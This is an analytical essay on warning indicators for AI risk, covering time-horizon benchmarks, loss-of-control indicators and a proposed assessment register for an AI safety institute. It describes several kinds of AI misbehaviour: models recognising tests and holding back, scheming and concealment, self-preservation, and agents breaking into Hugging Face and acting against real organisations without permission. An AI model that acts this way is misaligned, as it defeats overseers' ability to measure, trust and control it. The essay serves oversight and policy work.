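The alarm has to be set even lower to allow for jumps. To cover one rise from five hours to twelve, like the one that surprised Cotra, the tester on a three-month schedule would divide 1 hour 22 minutes by 2.4 and set the alarm at 34 minutes, only about one doubling above Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. An alarm that low would go off long before models became dangerous, so it could justify cheap precautions but hardly an expensive emergency programme.

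A good early-warning test also needs results between complete failure and complete success. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps a model finishes on "The Last Ones", an earlier range, so testers could see progress before any model reached the end. On Zero Energy, one tested model had no successes and the next succeeded in every completed run, so anyone waiting for a first success as the alarm would have had no time to respond.

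### Saturated tests and hidden ability

Cotra's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved most of the tasks and METR had few long ones left. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 17 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months, so an official who needed to know how soon models would reach 100 hours would have learned very little from it. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

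Hard tasks were already scarce in the original calculation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of its tasks took people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models when it was written, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which developers also train on for commercial reasons. A model's measured horizon could therefore grow faster than its ability at other work.

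Low test effort also hides ability, but less noticeably. When AISI raised its token limit, its estimate rose from about two hours to fourteen. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the February pace. Someone who used the capped figure as the current level in the formula would overestimate the warning time by more than a year.

AISI needs the cap to measure a trend, so a sensible compromise is to take the doubling time from the capped series and the current level from tests that give the model everything it can use. However, AISI found that recent models benefit more than older ones from extra tokens, so the true pace may be faster than the capped series suggests.

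If a model recognises a test and holds back enough to halve its measured horizon, officials overestimate the warning time by one doubling time. The error grows if newer models recognise tests more often than older ones, because the measured trend then flattens while real ability keeps rising. Testers cannot detect this from score charts alone, so they have to read the records of individual runs, compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, and look for models that fail tasks they have managed elsewhere.

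Public charts also omit some of the strongest models. METR publishes a horizon only once a model is public and staff trust the estimate, and each measurement takes at least one to two weeks. In May 2026, its list of models without a horizon included GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had broken AISI's trend. The charts also exclude models that developers use internally but have not released. If a company uses a model for three months before the public can, a warning based on public models comes three months late for any danger that arises inside the company.

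Access to internal models helps but can leave doubts. In its study of research acceleration at Anthropic, METR noted that much of the evidence the company later redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### What a doubling means

The formula treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress, which is debatable. Hours of horizon cannot be a straightforward scale of capability. Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was five hours, and Opus 4.6's was seven hours longer. If every hour counted equally, one update lasting a few months would have brought more progress than the whole previous history of AI, which few people would accept.

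Counting doublings instead of hours avoids the absurdity but assumes that the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. That assumption may be right. A multiplication that takes an adult a few seconds may take a child minutes, and a problem that takes a mathematician an afternoon may take a graduate student weeks of study. If the assumption is right, steady improvement in a model's underlying ability would appear as exponential growth in its time horizon, and the curve would be steep partly because of how human completion times rise with difficulty.

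Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested part of this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated the relationship between human completion time and difficulty for AI from the data, rather than assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task equally harder. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose close to steadily with each doubling. Increasing task length from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

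Models' time horizons seem to double quickly on easier tasks, and growth may then slow. If AISI's cyber tasks follow the same pattern, a doubling time measured partly on models with horizons below 30 minutes would make the danger look closer than it is. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are evidence against this, since both were above the trend at horizons longer than 30 minutes.

A general index has the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is harder to saturate because staff can keep adding new tests. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and higher than expected from the trend for reasoning models. But the size of a point depends on the statistical model behind the index, so a five-point gain at the top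 may not be the same improvement as a five-point gain lower down.

Part of the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 could also come from a change in the benchmarks used. Around that time, benchmark designers turned towards mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, where the new reasoning models were strongest. This shift could have affected both the index and METR's horizons, so their agreement that progress sped up may not be independent confirmation.

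The best defence of time horizons is that they can give useful warnings without measuring capability on a true scale. An indicator is useful if it moves predictably and its threshold marks a point where something changes in practice. METR found that an exponential curve fitted horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and the doubling time held up under ErnestScribbler's checks.

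That defence works better for dates than for claims about how much models have improved. It also makes the choice of threshold more important. An eight-hour threshold is arbitrary unless somebody has shown that models with an eight-hour horizon can do harm that earlier models could not.

Epoch AI's new statistical method allows a more modest use of the index, which is only to rank models by capability. The method gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. An institute could use such rankings to require a review whenever a model is probably more capable than every model its last report covered.

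### From test scores to harm

METR extended its tests on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research and concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some of the work but did worse where success depended on judgment.

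In one exercise, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations that models had designed. They considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on work like this to remain difficult to establish.

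Without a trend there is no doubling time, so the formula cannot give a warning. This gap is serious for automated research, the danger behind Anthropic's threshold, because choosing a good research direction depends largely on judgment. Repeated staff ratings can still show a change, but two ratings a year apart are too few to predict when models will do the work well.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizons also exaggerate what models do in real jobs. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates made by converting a model's score on Epoch's index into a METR-style horizon. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take nearly two years at 4.7 months each. Naam adds that OpenAI's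 real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, so the gap may take longer than that to close.

This is good evidence against using benchmark horizons to estimate when research will be automated, but it is less relevant to cyberattacks. A company's research involves many unclear goals and much unwritten knowledge, while a hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, as in the tests where models perform best. However, real attackers have to avoid detection, which AISI's earlier ranges did not test because nobody was defending those networks.

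Some tests resemble the harm more closely than others. Epoch AI ran GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, in an offline copy of a real situation in which a software maker has published a security fix that has not yet reached its users. The model worked out the weakness from the fix and built attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. It did not succeed against Chrome. An official can understand this result without knowing what a time horizon is, and the price suggests who could afford to repeat it. But a single demonstration does not show a trend, and a success by a model that anyone can already download is a late warning.

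Open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, which can add some warning time. If the main danger is criminals who rely on open models, and developers keep criminals from misusing the closed ones, the W of one month in the example becomes five to eight months. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, which would have made W seven to eleven months, so this margin is shrinking too.

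### Indicators for loss of control

Cyber indicators measure what a model can do for somebody. *Loss of control* means that an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, applies intelligence agencies' warning methods to this danger. Like Grabo, it separates indicators from indications.

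The paper proposes seven indicators. A useful indicator should be observable, have high diagnostic value, and appear early enough for people to act. Nobody can measure these qualities directly, because the danger is still hypothetical and so there are no past cases to count. The ratings below are therefore judgments based on how the paper defines each indicator.

| Indicator | Observable? | Diagnostic? | Early? |
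|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming: secretly pursuing other goals while appearing obedient | Poorly, because the model conceals it | Strongly, if confirmed | Possibly, if tests catch it |
| Manipulation of users or operators | Partly, in records of conversations | Weakly, unless it helps the model avoid oversight | Yes |
| Deception | Yes, where somebody can check the facts | Weakly, because false statements are common | Yes |
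| Self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown | Yes, in tests | Moderately; more so in ordinary use than in a staged test | Yes, in tests |
| Acquiring access or resources without permission | Yes, in access logs | Strongly, if the model had clear limits | Uncertain; it may already be part of the danger |
| Pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation | Only once the situation changes | Weakly, because it resembles an ordinary error | Yes |
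| Drift in behaviour between versions | Yes, by repeating the same tests | Weakly | Yes |

Unauthorised access is the best indicator for combining ease of detection with informativeness. Computer systems already record who opened what, and a model that takes credentials it was told not to use has clearly disobeyed an instruction. Confirmed scheming would be more informative, but analysts cannot rely on detecting it. The indicators that are easiest to find, such as deception, are the least informative because they appear in many models that people control without difficulty.

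According to the Institute for Security and Technology, all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products. This makes the list realistic but less useful for warning, because analysts learn little from an indicator that is always present. They need narrower indicators, much as Grabo broke "mobilisation" into observable steps. For example, "the model deceived someone" could become "the model hid an action from its operator after an explicit instruction to report it", with a count of how often this happens.

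The paper also sets warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work). Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm. The scale gives engineers and officials a common vocabulary, which they seem to need, since the think tank concluded from two simulations of a loss-of-control incident that officials understood the consequences poorly.

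The levels are less reliable as triggers. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could be classed as level 1 because it happened during an evaluation, or as level 2 or even 4 because the agents entered a real company's systems without permission. People who have to act on a level need to agree on it quickly, so the definitions should include a rule for which condition takes precedence when two conflict.

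Incident counts can also mislead because they rise with use. If a model breaks a rule once in every 100,000 tasks, a company that runs a million tasks a month will see about ten incidents. At ten million tasks it will see about a hundred, and the warning level may rise even though the model has not changed. Analysts therefore also need the number of tasks, which usually only the developer has.

According to the paper, loss of control will probably emerge gradually, which makes a ladder of levels attractive. If control instead fails soon after a large jump in capability, an organisation could go from level 2 to level 5 with no useful time in between. In that case, the indicators that would probably help most are those testers can check before release, such as whether a model resists shutdown or takes access it was refused. Even those would give little warning about a developer's newest model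 if outsiders cannot test it until the company is already using it.

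## How an AI safety institute could keep its judgments current

An institute can decide how to record, check and withdraw its own judgments, even if it cannot make a developer hand over its newest model. The design below combines practices from intelligence analysis, medicine and AI testing. Some are well supported by evidence, while others rest only on the testimony of former officials, and nobody appears to have tried them together.

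The core of this approach is a public register of the institute's standing judgments, the claims that ministers, companies and other agencies rely on now. Staff revise one entry at a time, without waiting for the next big report. AISI already publishes quickly. Its posts from 2026 include notes on single models, a report on an incident in its own testing, and a preliminary assessment of the Kimi K3 model's cyber abilities, written with its US counterpart, CAISI. But readers have to work out for themselves which earlier conclusions each post affects. If AISI kept a register, its staff would do that once for all readers.

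### What each entry contains

The example in the table is invented. It concerns open-weight models and a 30-step simulated attack on a defended network.

| Field | Invented example | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Before 1 October, an open-weight model will complete all 30 steps in at least five of ten runs | The NCSC's forecast to 2027 put capability and intention into one claim, so it could not revise them separately |
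| Probability | 20% | Kent's colleagues took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80% |
| Models covered | Open-weight models released by 5 January | Readers apply judgments to models that nobody tested |
| Coverage date | 5 January | Publication dates make old evidence look recent |
| Expiry date | 30 June | A 1954 estimate on Indochina had a 30-day limit in its title, so later readers knew not to rely on it |
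| Key assumptions | Open-weight models stay at least four months behind closed ones | Analysts of Iran in 1978 kept repeating a conclusion that depended on an unexamined assumption |
| Indicators | Steps completed by the best open-weight model; cost of a run | Writing the list makes specialists explain what to look for |
| Triggers | An open-weight model completes 20 steps; a credible report that one attacked a real company without human direction | Before the Falklands invasion the JIC had an indicator but no duty to check it |
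| Owner | A named analyst and a named deputy | The same case |

The evidence is best for the probability field, because the Canadian study showed that government analysts can make well-calibrated numerical forecasts. The case for most of the other fields rests on individual failures that those fields might have prevented.

Listing the assumptions behind each entry would also let staff search for every entry that relies on a given assumption. Nguyen, in *Scaling Intelligence*, writes that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign in which its Claude model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, across about thirty targets. If several entries had assumed that human hackers do most of the work in an intrusion, staff could have found all those entries on the day of the disclosure.

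The expiry date has the least evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even over a period of months, which argues for short dates but does not say how short. Where a capability has a measured trend, staff could use a simple rule:

time to expiry = time until the trend reaches the threshold ÷ the largest speed-up the judgment should survive

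AISI's estimated doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, a factor of 1.7. Suppose open-weight models would pass the invented test in ten months at the present pace. If the estimate were revised by the same factor again, they would pass it in 5.9 months (10 ÷ 1.7), so a judgment made on 5 January should expire around the end of June. This rule does not protect against a sudden jump, so the entry also needs triggers. For claims without a trend, such as whether a safeguard works, staff would have to use their own judgment to choose an expiry date and adjust it as they learn how long similar claims last.

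### Three speeds of revision

| | Notice | Amendment | Full reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Two working days after the news | 15 working days after the notice | The expiry date |
| Who may start it | Any analyst, or a named partner such as the NCSC | The owner, who must do so after a trigger; the head of assessment | The register's staff, by the calendar; the head of assessment at any time |
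| Review | One colleague checks the facts | A tester from another team and an appointed critic | Other agencies and outside experts |
| What it may change | Only the status, to "under review" | The claim, the probability and the models covered; it may shorten the expiry date but not extend it | Everything |
| Dissent | Anyone who thinks the notice unnecessary adds a line | Dissenters publish their own probability and reason | The same, after reopening earlier dissents |

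In a *notice*, staff state what has happened, which entries it may affect, and when they will decide what to do. They give no new probability, so they can send the notice before they agree on one. The owner cannot block the notice. The late warning of China's build-up in 1950 supports this rule. The WMD Commission wanted a similar flag on papers that agencies had come to doubt. Both arguments are drawn from failures, and neither is evidence that readers make better decisions after a notice.

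An *amendment* works like a Memorandum to Holders. It shows the old and new wording side by side, with the date and the reason for the change. It needs a deadline because the 1962 correction on Cuba took more than four months. As in a living review, staff rewrite the judgment only when new evidence could change it. They may not extend the judgment's expiry date, because they have examined only one new piece of evidence.

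A *full reassessment* starts from the entry's assumptions and is led by someone who did not write the entry. The reviewers compare their probability with both the original and the most recent one, so that they notice slow drift. The Afghan forecasts of 2021 suggest that frequent amendments can leave a wrong assumption in place. An institute could time reassessments to feed its regular reports. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that AISI plans further editions of the Trends Report. Six months is a reasonable maximum interval between reassessments for fast-moving capabilities, but no study has established it, and Anthropic found that a three-month cycle made its testing worse.

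### One cyber judgment over six months

All the events and numbers in this case are invented.

| Date | Event | What staff do | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | – | Publish the entry | 20% |
| 11 February | Routine result: a new open-weight model completes 13 steps | Log the test | 20% |
| 9 March | False alarm: a security firm reports an attack by an open-weight model | Send a notice on 10 March and withdraw it on 19 March | 20% |
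| 4 May | Trigger: another model completes 22 steps | Send a notice on 5 May | 20%, under review |
| 21 May | – | Publish an amendment | 60%, with one dissent at 33% |
| 30 June | Expiry: the reassessment is not ready | Mark the entry as expired | None |

The owner had expected the best open-weight model to complete 11 to 15 steps by February. It completed 13, so there was no reason to change the forecast. The log also records that fewer than 8 steps or more than 17 would have changed it, so readers learn much more than they would from "reviewed, no change".

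In March the security firm reports that criminals let a model break into a shipping company without directing it. The report matches the second trigger, and an analyst sends a notice the next day. The firm then shares its logs, which show that a person chose the route through the network and typed the decisive commands. The owner withdraws the notice and explains why. The alarm took up eight staff-days, and the institute keeps it in the record so that it can later count how often this trigger produces false alarms.

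After the May result, staff read the records of all ten runs before they change their estimate. In the best run, the model used a password that the testers had left in the network by mistake, so staff discard that run. The next best run reached 21 steps, which is still above the trigger. They judge that such a result by early May would be 60% likely if some open-weight model is going to pass before October and 10% likely if none is. The result is six times as likely in the first case, so the odds of a pass before October rise from 1 to 4 (20%) to 6 to 4 (60%).

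One tester disagrees. The last nine steps require the model to avoid an active defender, and the tester thinks many models will reach step 21 and stop there. On that view, the result is 30% likely even if no model passes, so the odds only double, to 2 to 4 (a 33% probability). The amendment includes both calculations so readers can see that the dispute is about how hard the last steps are.

The entry expires on 30 June, even though staff need two more weeks to finish the reassessment because they are waiting for results from a newer model. The 60% figure stays in the entry's history, but an official preparing a decision on 5 July can see that the institute no longer endorses it. The lapse is embarrassing for the institute, as it should be. The owner cannot extend the date, because an owner who could add two weeks would probably do so every time.

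### Staff and access to models

The people who test a capability should be responsible for the entries on it. Two or three others would track the dates, send reminders and organise the scoring, but write no judgments. This arrangement is a compromise in the dispute over whether to have separate warning staffs. It resembles the one behind the CIA's former quarterly on political instability, for which no accuracy figures are public. Managers would also have to keep some testers free of planned work, because a fully booked team cannot examine a new model in two days.

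Access matters more than organisation for judgments about the newest models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes such arrangements but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. In the United States, an executive order told federal agencies to write a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. A White House official said the agencies had finished it by 1 August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, but the government had not published the text.

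An institute should therefore plan for refusals. If a developer will not share a model, staff should list it as untested in the entry and set an earlier expiry date. This keeps readers from mistaking a missing test for a reassuring result, and it gives the developer a small reason to cooperate. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without company involvement.

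An institute that retests in a hurry could cause the kind of incident it is supposed to warn about. AISI disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later tightened the security of its test systems. An institute should be able to issue a notice without waiting for a new test, so that staff have time to prepare the test safely.

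### Confidential annexes

Some evidence cannot go into a public register. Anthropic says that details of its safety work could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with companies until December 2025. Under this design, AISI would put results it cannot publish in an annex for cleared officials.

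METR has reviewed Anthropic under different terms. For the review of 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November study, Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An institute should insist on at least the November terms, because readers cannot rely on a company leaving its veto unused.

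A harder problem arises when the annex changes the judgment. Suppose staff test an unreleased model and the result moves their estimate from 20% to 70%. Raising the public figure the next day would in effect publish the result, while leaving it at 20% would mislead everyone without clearance. The least bad option is probably to mark the entry "under review" and give no figure until the developer releases the model or agrees to a wording. This also reveals something, but less, because staff put entries under review for many other reasons.

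### Scoring old judgments

Many official warnings are too vague to score. In June 2026 an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models were months away from being capable of major cyberattacks that could overwhelm government and business defences (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Three months and eighteen months both fit "months away", and nobody has specified which defences a model would have to overwhelm. To turn the warning into an entry that can be scored, the agencies would have to choose a test, a date and a probability.

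The institute can score the invented cyber entry on the tournament's Brier scale, where lower scores are better. If an open-weight model passes on 20 August, the original forecast of 20% scores 1.28, the amended forecast of 60% scores 0.32, and the dissenting forecast of 33% scores 0.89. Weighted by the number of days each official figure stood, the entry scores 1.05, much worse than the 0.5 for a forecast of 50% throughout. If no model had passed before October, the entry would have scored 0.23, and the dissent would have scored better than the amendment. One result is not enough to distinguish a bad judgment from an unlucky one, so the institute needs dozens.

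The institute can learn sooner from process measures, such as the days from each trigger to its notice, the share of notices that staff withdrew, and the number of days that entries stayed expired without a replacement. None of these depends on hindsight about what staff should have believed. A university or audit office should do the scoring on a fixed date each year, since the institute could let its own reviews lapse, as the CIA did with its validity studies. The institute should mark its most important entries when it creates them, so that success on many easy forecasts cannot hide failures on the important ones.

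### Three other proposals

Jen Easterly, who directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed a federal AI risks council that would meet weekly in an article for *The New York Times* in late August 2026. The *Oman Observer* reprinted the article without a byline as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), but *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) quotes it and names Easterly as the author.

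Technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones. They would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation for these signals and consider how to respond if it were true. Each week they would send a classified assessment to one White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or law, and points to a collaborative at the cyber agency where rival companies shared sensitive information.

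The strongest part of the proposal is that an official must decide what happens next. A register has no such official, and its entries can be current without anyone acting on them. The weekly question is riskier because, as Kent warned, officials may stop listening if they constantly hear worst cases. Company leaders would also help judge their own models, and they may not know what those models have done. By Easterly's own account, OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

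Easterly follows the 9/11 Commission in blaming a failure of imagination. Lawson disagrees, arguing that officials before 2001 imagined too many exotic threats, including cyber and biological terrorism, and did not know which to concentrate on. Lawson shows that such worries were common, but not that they caused the failure. If Davis was right that officials had received and believed warnings of a major al-Qaeda attack, the main problem was not how much they imagined, and Easterly's accountable official is a better remedy than the search for dangerous stories.

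*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), published through the Hoover Institution at Stanford, presents a provisional framework. It defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic field and requires a major response. The surprise can come from the invention itself, its timing, an unintended use, rapid adoption, delayed side effects or a combination of technologies.

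Their main AI example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model shocked American policymakers in January 2025 but not most AI researchers. Policymakers had assumed that China could not compete without the most advanced chips, but Chinese engineers had adapted their software to the hardware they had. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* lists public signs dating back to 2023, including Chinese press profiles and articles by a private research firm, although it acknowledges they are easier to see in hindsight. A register could have listed the assumption about chips, but the entry would have helped only if the person responsible for it had been in regular contact with researchers.

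Langan Riekhof and Lin also want a permanent devil's advocate among policymakers, rehearsed response plans, and reviews of why leaders ignored a warning as well as why analysts failed to give one. The last idea would improve the register, because investigators could later tell poor analysis from inaction if each notice recorded who received it and what they decided. The devil's advocate is less certain to help, because Betts warns that colleagues come to treat such criticism as a ritual.

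*Capability-based planning* asks what a government must be able to do in many different crises, and so depends less on a current forecast of which one is coming. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, explain the need with an example from medicine. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Their method has three steps:

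1. Planners collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, give eight combinations per class, and planners look for a scenario to fit each.
2. They list response capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario they ask whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.
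3. They apply a decision rule, such as choosing whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring.

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%. These figures only illustrate the method, because the team rated just 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself.

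If a government can already contain a deployed model, an outdated probability does less harm, because the response works whether the risk is 20% or 60%. Preparation also shortens the response time, and cutting that from nine months to three would add six months to the warning time in the earlier formula. But the method still depends partly on forecasts. Planners have to guess how fast each crisis would unfold, and new models can make those guesses wrong. Their choice of scenarios can also reflect the last crisis, as when 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise concerned terrorism. The plan also doesn't specify when to use the powers it creates, so a government would still need triggers.

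### Objections to the register

A minister who receives every notice will soon stop reading them if most are false. Suppose the register has 40 entries with two triggers each, and each trigger has a 2% chance of a false alarm every month. That gives about 19 false notices a year, so if five others are justified, roughly four in five are false. The institute should therefore send each notice only to people who have asked to follow that entry. A company that follows three entries would receive one or two false notices a year. Staff should also tighten any trigger that repeatedly gives false alarms, though they will sometimes tighten the wrong one.

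If the estimated probability of a danger rises to 60% and then falls back to 30%, ministers could impose a measure and then drop it, which costs companies money and makes the next measure less credible. One remedy is to set a lower threshold for ending a precaution than for starting it. For example, a government might begin a precaution at 40% and end it only after two full reassessments put the probability below 25%. It would then keep some precautions too long, but that is a minor drawback where the danger is hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments may not recognise a point of no return when they reach it. Barnett works for an institute that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, but readers can accept earlier triggers for irreversible events without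 sharing that aim.

Politicians also change course for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I* (Easterly, 2026) recounts that the US president was due to sign an order in May 2026 asking companies to submit new models for review before release, but scrapped it hours before the signing over fears for the private sector. Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order with a shorter review. A register can't prevent such reversals, but it can publicly record what the institute had advised on each date.

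**Pressure from companies and ministers.** A company can make access depend on gentle wording, and a minister may want an alarming entry held back until after an election. Fixed triggers and automatic expiry help because anyone who wants to delay a revision has to break a published rule. Ministers and companies should be able to request a review, on the record, but not edit the text. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially. METR takes no payment but accepts access and computing tokens from companies, and a government institute would depend on companies for access in the same way. It would also depend on ministers for its budget, and rules about editing can't change that.

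**Staff time.** The figures here are invented but plausible. Checking 40 entries for half a day each per week takes 920 staff-days over a 46-week year. Twenty amendments at 15 days each add 300, and reassessing every entry twice a year, at 20 days each time, adds 1,600. The total of 2,820 days is the work of about 13 people, not counting any testing. Full reassessments take more than half of that time, so the institute would save the most time by reassessing slow-moving subjects only once a year. A register of 15 entries would need about five people and would be a sensible way to start.

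Even five may be hard to find. An evaluator quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI and unable to build tests fast enough. If the institute moves people from building tests to maintaining the register, it will update entries on time, but they will be about tests that no longer measure anything. AI forecasting systems could do some of the routine checks, and AISI has released a tool that saves computing costs by stopping an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, but neither replaces the people who design tests.

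A register full of recent dates looks reliable even when the evidence is weak. Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so staff could check an entry every week with a test that can no longer detect a change. Each entry should therefore include the date when its main test last showed a difference between the leading models. Every quarter, outsiders should also pick a few entries at random, including ones that no trigger has flagged, and repeat the work from the beginning.

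Random checks of the register's entries cannot find a risk that nobody entered. For example, a register that listed only attacks by criminals and states would have had no entry for the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Staff can at least record every serious event that the register did not cover, and the outside scorers can count these omissions along with the wrong forecasts.
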